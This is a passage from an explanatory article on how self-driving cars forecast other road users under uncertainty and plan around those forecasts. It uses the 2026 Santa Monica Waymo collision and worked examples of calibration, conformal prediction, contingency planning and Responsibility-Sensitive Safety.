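Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, argues that companies give this kind of caution too little weight. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he discusses a Zoox robotaxi that hit the opening door of a parked car in January 2026. Zoox said that the driver opened the door suddenly and that contact was unavoidable. Koopman replies that a careful driver who sees someone finish parking on a busy shopping street might slow down or move over before a door opens.

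### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency investigating the crash, published preliminary facts in March. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school at about 8:30 a.m. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph in clear weather on a dry road.

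Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane, to the Waymo car's left. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth one, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went around the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly behind the next one, a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but still hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier.

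Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the report Waymo filed, also gives a speed of 6 mph. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary facts do not include an impact speed, a detection time or a comparison with a human driver.

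At 17 mph (7.6 m/s), a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 4.1 m to stop once the brakes take hold. Slowing to 6 mph takes 3.6 m, so on Waymo's figures the car needed about half a metre more to stop before hitting the girl. At the same braking rate, Waymo's hypothetical human driver, who hits her at 14 mph, would have started to brake about 0.3 s later than the car did. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the car's faster reaction probably made the girl's injuries less severe.

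A slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. Braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount whatever its starting speed. Here the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253, so it could have stopped in the same braking distance from √253, or about 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would have stopped before reaching her, assuming that she appeared at the same distance ahead. She had also crossed most of the car's width when it hit her, so she might have got clear if it had arrived slightly later.

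Koopman similarly criticizes Waymo's comparison because its model of a human driver starts when the child becomes visible, so the comparison does not test whether the car should already have been going more slowly. He told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have faster reflexes than older ones but worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told Axios that Waymo should release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. There was good reason to expect children, since the car had just stopped at the school. But the car was driving 8 mph below the limit, and Koopman offers no measurements of how fast careful drivers pass that queue.

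NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The document describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes it as waiting in a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters for forecasting because people are more likely to get out of a double-parked vehicle than one waiting in traffic, although in this case a child got out of a waiting vehicle.

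NHTSA also asked Waymo for the paths the car had predicted for nearby road users, and for documents on how its cars detect children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so readers cannot tell from it whether the car had allowed for a person hidden by the queue. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

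## Can a predictor's probabilities be trusted?

If a predictor gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 10% chance of crossing, about one in ten such pedestrians should cross. Otherwise the planner will brake too often or too rarely. How far the planner can rely on this probability depends partly on where the uncertainty comes from.

### Uncertain people and uncertain models

*Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-junction where drivers are equally likely to turn left or right. Uncertainty about which way a driver will turn is aleatoric, meaning it comes from real variation in what people do. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example because its training data contained few T-junctions.

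More data reduces only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Suppose a predictor uses n recordings to estimate the share p of drivers who turn left. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). If p is 0.5, the error is 16 percentage points with ten recordings, 5 with a hundred and 0.5 with ten thousand. By then the estimate is almost exact, but the next driver is still equally likely to turn either way. Only a new kind of input, such as the car's turn signal, would make that driver easier to predict.

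If the uncertainty is aleatoric, the planner can rely on the 50% figure and prepare for both turns, but if it is epistemic, the figure may be wrong.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if events it assigns a probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. The table shows how to check this, using invented numbers for 10,000 people near a kerb.

| Stated chance of crossing | People | Expected to cross | Crossed | Observed rate |
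|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 80 | 160 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 140 | 14% |
| 50% | 600 | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 340 | 85% |

Of the 1,000 people given a 10% chance of crossing, 140 crossed, so the predicted chance was too low. The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps across rows, weighting each by its row's share of the forecasts. Here it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.04 × 5 = 1.4 percentage points. This average is small even though people in the top row crossed twice as often as predicted.

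*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that a calibrated predictor can also be useless. In this example, 9.4% of people crossed overall. A predictor that gave everyone a 9.4% chance of crossing would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not distinguish a person walking towards the road from one waiting for a bus.

Engineers can often correct the probabilities after training. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) describes methods that leave the network unchanged and adjust its outputs using held-out data. One of them, temperature scaling, divides the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant T. With T = 1.2, the four stated probabilities become 2.1%, 13.8%, 50% and 86.2%, close to the observed rates. But temperature scaling doesn't change which outcome ranks highest, so it cannot undo the distorted rankings that winner-takes-all training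 can produce. It also makes the same correction in every scene, familiar or not.

### Negative log-likelihood

Negative log-likelihood scores each forecast as −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. The last column below gives the average score if 2% of people cross.

| Stated chance of crossing | Score if the person crosses | Score if the person stays | Average score |
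|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.105 | 0.149 |
| 2% | 3.91 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.010 | 0.102 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.139 |

A predictor gets the best average score by forecasting the true rate. However, forecasting a 1% risk when the true risk is 2% worsens the average by only 0.004, which is easy to miss in a benchmark result.

For a forecast position with a round Gaussian spread of standard deviation σ, the negative log-likelihood score is log(2πσ²) + d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance between the forecast and actual positions. If the forecast is 2 m off, the score is 8.5 for σ = 0.5 m, 3.7 for σ = 2 m and 6.5 for σ = 10 m. Higher scores are worse, so the score penalises a spread that is either too narrow or too wide.

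Training on this score does not guarantee calibration. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, tested the calibration of several pedestrian predictors on ETH and UCY. If a two-dimensional Gaussian prediction is perfectly calibrated, 86% of actual positions fall within two standard deviations and 99% within three. For Social LSTM on the ETH recordings, only 67% fell within two and 82% within three.

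One proposed explanation for unreliable probabilities is that a network can lower its training score more easily by improving the predicted position than by learning a realistic spread. Overfitting probably contributes too, since a network that fits its training tracks closely will learn a spread that is too small for new ones. An alternative training loss directly penalises the gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed shares of outcomes. It cut Social LSTM's average gap across four datasets from 12 to 7 percentage points. For a newer network, DSTIGCN, the gap with the new loss was 5.6 points on places included in training but 15.2 points on places left out.

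### Why overconfidence about rare events matters most

Overconfidence contributed to a Zoox robotaxi's crash in Las Vegas in 2025. It is most dangerous when it makes a rare event look negligible. If the true chance that someone will cross is 60% and the forecast is 50%, the car slows down either way. But if the true chance is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%, the planner may ignore the person. For a fleet that passes 100,000 people at the kerb each day, forecasts of 0.1% would imply that 100 of them will step out, when the real number is 1,000.

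Such small probabilities are also the hardest to check. If the true rate of crossing is 0.1%, about ten of 10,000 forecasts will be followed by a crossing, but chance alone could easily make that number five or fifteen.

*CoSel* (2026), which presents a driving system tested in simulated towns, shows that a predictor can overestimate moderate risks while missing others completely. When the system used detections from both the car and roadside sensors, 24% of paths with a predicted collision risk of 35% led to contact, as did 46% of those with a predicted risk of 65%. When it used only the car's own detections, 7.1% of paths with a predicted risk of zero led to contact with another road user. Adding the roadside sensors cut this to 2.9%, so many of the missed collisions probably involved road users that the car had not detected. Recalibrating the forecasts would not fix those misses, because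 the predictor makes no forecasts for undetected road users.

Making every forecast vaguer is an unsafe remedy. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) warns of "probability dilution", in which a wide spread lowers the calculated risk at every point. Suppose a car with an 8 m² footprint plans to drive over a pedestrian's predicted position. With a standard deviation of 2 m, the calculated chance of a collision is roughly 30%. With a standard deviation of 20 m, it is about 0.3%, so the same path looks safer because the forecast is less certain.

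### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks, usually trained separately from different random starting points. They tend to agree on situations that were common in the training data and to disagree on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Distelzweig and colleagues calculate it from entropy H, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

epistemic uncertainty = H(average forecast) − average of H(each forecast)

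If two networks both forecast a 50% chance of a left turn at the T-junction, each forecast has an entropy of 1 bit and so does their average. The difference is zero, so all the uncertainty is about the driver's choice. If one network forecasts a 95% chance of a left turn and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each forecast has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The epistemic part is therefore 0.71 bits. A planner that received only the average could not distinguish the two cases.

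On nuScenes, the best ensemble of three networks had a correlation of 0.39 between its total uncertainty and its prediction error, compared with 0.15 to 0.27 for single networks. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in error. When Distelzweig and colleagues damaged the inputs, for example by shuffling a vehicle's history or deleting three quarters of the lanes, epistemic uncertainty rose clearly. An ensemble of three different network designs performed best on these damaged inputs.

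Running an ensemble of several networks also takes time. Dropout takes less computation to train because it uses a single network, which it runs several times with random parts switched off. However, *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (2022) notes that dropout is less robust than an ensemble when conditions change.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Real changes of place and weather are harder to detect than shuffled histories. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) tests detectors on the Shifts dataset, whose test scenes include cities, rain and snow that were absent from the training data. It reports AUROC, which is how often a detector gives a higher score to a random unfamiliar scene than to a random familiar one. Guessing would achieve 50%. Two detectors based on ensembles of five networks achieved 52.1% and 50.9%, and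 the best earlier method achieved 56.8%.

Their own detector scored 71.0%. It splits a road user's recorded track in half and forecasts the second half from the first, so it can check the forecast immediately. It then calculates the gradient of the error, which measures how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit the track. Using only the size of the error was almost useless, at 51.0%, perhaps because familiar scenes can also be hard to forecast.

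In a separate test on Argoverse, the training data excluded left turns, right turns or fast driving, and the detector was then tested on recognising them as unfamiliar. AUROC was between 70% and 79%, but the results varied noticeably between training runs. At 71%, the detector wrongly ranks 29% of pairs made up of one excluded and one ordinary case, so a planner that slowed down for every alarm would often do so needlessly.

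Another approach is to compare earlier forecasts with what road users then did. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, keep a running total of the evidence for a change:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(g(eₜ)/f(eₜ)))

Here eₜ is the latest prediction error, f is the distribution of errors in familiar conditions and g is the distribution in unfamiliar ones. Errors that fit g better than f raise the total, and the detector gives an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Because errors are normally larger downtown than on a freeway, Guo and Su use separate distributions and thresholds for easy and hard traffic. This raised AUROC from 0.87 to 0.93 with one predictor and from 0.89 to 0.95 with another. The detector and predictor together took 5.1 ms, compared with 38.7 ms for an ensemble.

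These figures can't be compared with the 71% on Shifts, because Guo and Su created the unfamiliar conditions by altering tracks to cause large errors. The alarm also came late, after an average of 8.2 time steps when they knew g and 12.4 when they did not. At nuScenes's rate of two steps a second, those delays would be about four and six seconds.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a region around a forecast position, sized to contain the actual position with a chosen probability. For example, the region could have a 90% chance of containing the place where a pedestrian will be in three seconds. The method works with any predictor, and the errors need not follow a Gaussian distribution.

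1. Choose 99 cases that the predictor did not train on, and measure how far each forecast was from the actual position.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest. In general, with n errors and an allowed miss rate α, take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Draw a circle with that radius around each new forecast. If the 90th smallest error is 2.4 m, the radius is 2.4 m.

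The method works because the new error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99. For a 99.9% target, the same formula requires at least 999 original errors.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The new position then falls inside the circle with at least 90% probability, averaged over possible calibration sets and new cases. Because this is an average, coverage can be lower in some kinds of scene. If 90% of cases are straight driving and 10% are turns, the circles could cover 95% of the straight paths and only 45% of the turns and still reach 90% overall.

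The coverage guarantee also holds only on average across sets of calibration cases, so an individual set can give a radius that is too small. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 sets of 1,000 calibration errors from constant-velocity forecasts on nuScenes. Coverage averaged 90.1%, but only 55% of the sets gave a radius that covered 90% of the other cases. Radii of 26 to 27 m, instead of 24 m, achieved this for nearly every set.

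A 24 m circle would cover most of a junction. Conformal prediction measures how poor a forecast is without improving it. Researchers often scale the region by the predictor's own uncertainty, so that easy cases get smaller regions. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies a conformal step to the spread estimated by an ensemble or dropout, and reports coverage close to its 95% target.

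### Does traffic meet the conditions?

Consecutive moments in traffic are not independent. Ninety-nine frames from one drive may show the same car waiting at the same light, so they contain much less information than frames from 99 drives. Errors along one path are also linked, and 90% coverage at each time step does not give 90% coverage of the whole path. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) mentions the simple fix of dividing the allowed miss rate among the steps. For an eight-second forecast with 80 steps, each step would then need at least 799 calibration cases and 99.875% coverage, which makes the predicted regions very large.

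*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead models how errors at different steps are related, and calibrates separately for each type of driving. The table gives its results for eight-second forecasts on nuPlan, a large driving dataset, with a 90% target.

| Type of driving | Whole paths covered | Average region |
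|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² |
| Lane changes | 88.3% | 233 m² |
| Intersections | 91.6% | 691 m² |

The intersection region is as large as a circle with a radius of about 15 m. With a 95% target, it grows to 1,312 m². A path counts as covered if it stays inside the regions around any one predicted mode, so a planner would have to avoid the regions around every mode to benefit from the stated coverage.

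A change in what drivers are doing can affect a predictor's errors more than a move to another city. In tests by Long and colleagues, the 90th-percentile error was almost the same in Boston and Singapore (23.9 m and 23.7 m), but a radius calibrated on vehicles going straight covered only 66.9% of turning vehicles. These tests used a constant-velocity predictor, which learns nothing specific to a city, so the move could affect a neural predictor more.

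Even a valid prediction region covers only what the calibration included. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) notes that its guarantee applies to a fixed set of objects and times, and that it does not show that the robot has a safe response.

### Regions that adapt

Several methods enlarge the region to allow for a change in conditions. Long and colleagues calibrated them on straight driving and tested them on turns, again with a 90% target.

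| Method | Coverage of turns | Draws that reached 90% | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| Robust, guaranteed on average | 90.5% | 66% | 30.2 m |
| Allows every error to grow by 8 m | 91.8% | 97% | 31.1 m |
| Robust, guaranteed for most draws | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |

All three enlarged versions need a limit, set in advance, on how much conditions may change. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Long and colleagues describe estimating this limit from data as an open problem. If the mix of cases changes in a known way, the software can instead give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) discusses this remedy for settings where hard cases become more common.

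Adaptive conformal inference, a 2021 method that *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) summarises, does without exchangeability by adjusting the region as results arrive. With a 90% target, a typical rule is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + 0.01 × (0.1 − mₜ)

where aₜ is the miss rate used to choose the next radius, and mₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers a by 0.009, which enlarges the region, and each success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes balance one miss, so over time about 10% of forecasts miss. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a related method, which switches to online updating when a statistical test finds that the new data no longer match the calibration data.

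This guarantee applies to the average over time, so a car's forecasts could meet it by being right on long straight roads, even if they were wrong at most junctions. The correction is also slow, because a six-second forecast can't be checked until six seconds have passed.

### When the car changes the traffic it is forecasting

A change in how the car drives can also invalidate the calibration. Suppose engineers calibrate the prediction regions with data from a car that drives assertively, then give the regions to its planner. The car now leaves larger gaps, and pedestrians who used to wait start to step out in front of it. Because people behave differently, the predictor's old errors are no longer representative. Recalibrating changes the regions, which changes the car's driving and people's behaviour. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) identifies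 this circular dependence as the reason exchangeability fails.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) recalibrates repeatedly as the car's behaviour changes, and sets out conditions under which this process settles. In simulations with two or three road users, the method avoided collisions and improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. The result depends on how realistically the simulated road users react to the car, because the method calibrates its prediction regions on those reactions.

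## How does the car use an uncertain forecast to avoid a collision?

The planner checks candidate paths against the forecasts, but if it rejected every path that someone could conceivably block, the car would never move in a city. Planners differ mainly in which possible futures they guard against and how long they wait before committing to a response.

Suppose the car is travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), 35 m from a crosswalk, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The forecast gives a 90% chance that she stays there and a 10% chance that she walks across.

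### Checking a path against the forecasts

Huang and colleagues build their candidate paths from smooth curves five seconds long, each ending at a chosen speed between a full stop and the speed limit. The planner compares the car's outline with the predicted outline of each road user at every time step.

Road users whose paths cross collide only if they reach the same place at the same time. If the ego vehicle is 4.8 m long and holds its speed, it occupies the pedestrian's path from 2.6 s to 3.0 s from now. If she starts walking immediately at 1.4 m/s, from 2 m outside the 2 m strip that the car will sweep, she is in the strip from 1.4 s to 2.9 s, so the two intervals overlap. If she had set off half a second earlier, she would have left the strip a quarter of a second before the car arrived, which is still a smaller margin than planners usually require.

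Because her timing is uncertain, the planner calculates a collision probability:

P = ∫_A p(y) dy

Here y is the other road user's position and heading relative to the ego vehicle, p is the forecast density, and A is the set of positions and headings at which the two outlines overlap. When the forecast has several modes, the planner multiplies each mode's collision probability by the probability of that mode and adds the results. If the pedestrian has a 10% chance of crossing, and a 60% chance of being in the strip at the same time as the car if she does, the total collision probability is 6%.

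This integral is slow to compute for rectangular vehicles. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) cover each vehicle with overlapping circles and count a collision when a circle on one vehicle and a circle on the other have centres closer than the sum of their radii. The circles stick out slightly beyond the bodywork, so the result can overstate the forecast's collision probability but never understate it. If the forecast is wrong, the result can still understate the actual risk.

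Collision probability gives a scrape at walking pace the same weight as a fatal impact. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore define risk as expected severity, which multiplies the density inside the integral by a severity s. In their worked version, when the ego vehicle drives into the side of another road user,

s = w · m_e m_o / (2(m_e + m_o)) · v²

where m_e and m_o are the two masses, v is the ego vehicle's speed and w is a weight that the designers choose. For two cars of 2,000 kg, the mass term is 500 kg. For the same car and a 70 kg pedestrian, it is 34 kg. Energy alone would therefore rank hitting a pedestrian far below hitting another car at the same speed, although the pedestrian is much more likely to die, so w has to correct for this. Designers also have to decide whose harm counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) distinguishes risk from the ego vehicle's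 perspective from collective risk.

### Expected cost or a cap on probability

A planner can add up penalties for collision severity, delay and discomfort, and choose the path with the lowest expected total. For example, slowing for a pedestrian might carry a penalty of 3 units, and hitting her at 30 mph a penalty of 10,000. Alternatively, the planner can reject every path whose collision probability exceeds a cap, called a chance constraint, and choose the quickest or most comfortable of the rest.

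| Chance of hitting her at full speed | Expected cost of holding speed | Minimise expected cost | Cap of 1% | Cap of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| 0.5% | 50 | Slows | Holds speed | Slows |
| 0.05% | 5 | Slows | Holds speed | Holds speed |
| 0.01% | 1 | Holds speed | Holds speed | Holds speed |

If the planner only caps the probability of a collision, it ignores any risk below the cap, however severe the collision would be. A 1% cap would let a fleet that passes 100,000 people a day take a 0.5% risk with each of them, which would cause about 500 collisions a day. A realistic cap has to be far lower, and probabilities that small are the hardest to check.

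Minimising expected cost takes severity into account, but the result depends on the cost designers assign to a death. If they set it at 500 units instead of 10,000, a 0.5% risk of a death adds only 2.5 units to the expected cost, and the car holds its speed. The method can also accept a substantial chance of a minor collision. A 20% chance of a scrape that costs 10 units adds only 2 units, which is less than the cost of slowing down. Huang and colleagues learn the cost weights from human driving instead of setting them by hand, but ordinary recordings contain so few crashes that they probably provide little information about how much a crash should cost.

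*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* minimises expected cost while capping the probability of a collision at each time step. Over 50 steps, a cap of 0.1% per step could allow a total risk of 0.1% if the same predicted futures cause the collision at every step, or up to 5% if different futures do. A robust constraint is stricter, and *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) describes it as covering every state with a non-zero probability. A Gaussian forecast gives every point on the map a non-zero probability, so the designers would have to cut off its tails before the car could move.

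An overconfident forecast makes all the probability-based methods less reliable. Every planner in the table holds speed when the forecast risk is 0.01%, even if the true risk is ten times higher. Conformal regions give the planner an area to avoid instead of a probability, but at intersections these regions can be too large to drive around.

### Keeping a safe response to every mode

The car can put off deciding whether to stop for the pedestrian as long as it can still stop in time. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs 29.9 m to stop, which leaves 5.1 m to spare, so it can wait about 0.4 s. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs 12.8 m and can wait about 1.7 s. These times include the delay before the brakes take hold. If that delay is half a second, the car has about 1.2 s to decide on a stop at 7 m/s², and it is already slightly too late to stop at 3 m/s².

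Slowing slightly while the forecast is uncertain means the car can brake less hard later if it has to stop. Suppose the car decides whether to stop after one second, and full braking starts half a second after that. If it has held its speed until then, it must brake at 6.0 m/s² to stop before the crosswalk, compared with 4.4 m/s² if it has been slowing gently at 1 m/s². If the pedestrian stays at the kerb, the car can speed up again and loses less than 0.2 s.

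A contingency planner chooses one immediate action, then a separate continuation for each mode of the forecast. *CogDrive* (2025), for example, plans a short emergency path that has to remain safe in all the predicted modes. Other planners don't prepare a separate response for each mode. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a pedestrian stays where she is and a 10% chance that she steps into the road. A planner that follows only the most likely mode would hold its speed, while one that needs a single path to suit both modes would stop for her whatever she does.

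Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, write the problem as minimising

Σ_s π_s Σₖ J(z_{k,s}, u_{k,s}), with u_{k,i} = u_{k,j} for all k ≤ k_b

Each branch s covers one or more predicted modes and has a probability π_s. At time step k, z is the car's state and u is its steering and acceleration commands. J is the cost. The condition on the right requires any two branches i and j to use the same commands until the branching time k_b. An unlikely mode has little influence on comfort and progress, but the car still needs a safe response to it because each branch must avoid collisions in all the modes it covers.

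The branching time is difficult to choose. If the car branches too early, it may commit before the other road user's behavior is clear, but if it waits too long, at least one of the branches may no longer be safe to follow. In one simulated intersection with 12 other road users, the planner estimated that it needed 1.7 s to predict their behavior with enough confidence, but could keep both branches open for only 0.9 s. It replaced the faster branch with a more cautious one that allowed the longer wait.

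Bouzidi and colleagues compared several planners in 100 simulated merges.

| Plan | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Average speed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely mode only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s | 36 ms |
| One path for four modes | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s | 64 ms |
| A branch for each of four modes | 92% | 7% | 1% | 7.8 m/s | 233 ms |
| Modes grouped into two branches | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s | 64 ms |

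The two-branch planner was safer and faster than the planner that used only the most likely mode. However, zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The simulated drivers also followed a standard car-following formula, so they were more predictable than real drivers.

### Decision trees and hidden intentions

A contingency plan is a small decision tree in which the car acts, observes what happens and acts again. Suppose slowing firmly now carries a penalty of 3 units, as before. Waiting a second carries a penalty of 8 if the pedestrian crosses, because the car has to brake hard, and 0.5 if she stays. With a 10% chance that she crosses, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25. This is less than 3, so waiting is better.

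This assumes that the car will know her intention after a second. If it mistakes 1% of crossing pedestrians for people who are staying and hits them, the expected penalty for waiting rises by 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10 units, and slowing now becomes much better. Bouzidi and colleagues use a formula that also assumes the uncertainty is gone by the branching time.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, does not need this assumption. It treats her intention as a hidden state and keeps a belief b, which is a probability for each possible state. After the car takes action a and makes observation o, the new belief is

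b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) Σ_s p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts how the state may have changed from s to s′, and p(o | s′) adjusts that prediction for what the car observed. The solution is a policy that gives an action for every belief, including uncertain ones. The policy can include actions that give the car more information, such as moving slightly sideways to see past a parked van. Finding the policy takes a lot of computation. With three possible actions and three possible observations at each step, the tree of possible sequences has 59,049 branches after five steps, for one pedestrian. Contingency planning is one of several ways to approximate the full problem in real time.

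### Reachable sets

Some methods replace probabilities with limits on what a road user can do. A reachable set contains every state possible within those limits. If an oncoming car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake at up to 8 m/s² and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it will be between 6 m and 26 m further along its lane after two seconds, and between 6 m and 64 m after four. If the limits are correct, staying outside this set prevents a collision whatever the driver intends.

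The sets of positions that other road users might occupy soon fill a junction, so a planner that tried to avoid them over the next eight seconds would rarely be able to enter. The planner can instead check only the next short movement and an emergency stop after it. If the new movement leaves no safe stop, the car carries out the stop it checked in the previous cycle, although another vehicle could still hit it once it has stopped.

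Bouzidi and colleagues instead use reachable sets to find where the ego vehicle can go. For each predicted mode, they calculate the positions and speeds that the ego vehicle could reach at the next step and remove those that would cause a collision. Repeating this over the four-second horizon gives a collision-free corridor for that mode. If the corridors for two modes mostly overlap, the planner merges them into their shared part, so one branch is safe for both modes. The method protects only against the futures included in the forecast.

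### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also works with limits, but bases them on what a careful driver may reasonably assume about other people. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that a car boxed in on a highway cannot prevent others from hitting it, so they aim for a self-driving car that never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

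RSS turns five rules into mathematics: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others have not given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For following another car, the minimum safe gap is

d = [vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)]₊

- v is the speed of the following car, and v_f is the speed of the car in front.
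- ρ is the response time before the following car brakes.
- a is the most that it may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least that it will then brake.
- b_max is the most that the car in front is assumed to brake.
- The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms are the distance the following car covers during the response time, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at 13.4 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then d = 6.7 + 0.25 + 25.9 − 11.2 = 21.6 m, or a gap of 1.6 s.

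When the gap falls below d, the following car must make a "proper response", which means staying within the acceleration limit until the response time is over, then braking at a rate of at least b_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula allows for the worst case, so the car cannot hit the one in front during this response. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the proof covers the whole drive. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the aim as making collision avoidance a mathematical theorem.

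The theorem applies only when its assumptions hold. If the car in front hits a stationary truck, it stops almost instantly, a deceleration far beyond any normal b_max. Assuming that every car in front could do this raises the required gap to 32.9 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this assumption would prevent normal traffic flow. The worst-case calculation leaves some slack, though. A following car that doesn't accelerate and brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 17.9 m to stop, so it would avoid even this crash from 21.6 m back.

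### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulation to set these values. The nearest thing to a common basis is IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE. It lists the minimum assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers have to consider in their safety models for a set of driving scenarios. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) says behaviour is reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. The assumptions are limits, which for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk include limits on speed, acceleration and change of heading.

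Certad and colleagues estimated limits on road users' behaviour from the highest values they measured in almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. In 1,464 cases of pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, the highest speed was 8.24 m/s. A planner that applied this limit to everyone would have to allow for people 8 m away stepping in front of the car within a second. The hardest braking by any vehicle with another behind it was only 2.0 m/s², a mild stop. If engineers used that value as b_max in the RSS example, the required following distance would be zero. Limits taken from a few hours of ordinary traffic can therefore make a planner far too cautious about one behaviour and not nearly cautious enough about another.

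The IEEE group that wrote the standard lists two related documents on its page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*: a 2024 companion guide on choosing and validating values, and an amendment, 2846a-2025. The standard does not cover prediction or perception errors, and following it does not guarantee that a system is safe. A company's car can therefore use sensible limits for pedestrians and still hit one that its sensors missed.

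### The cost of caution

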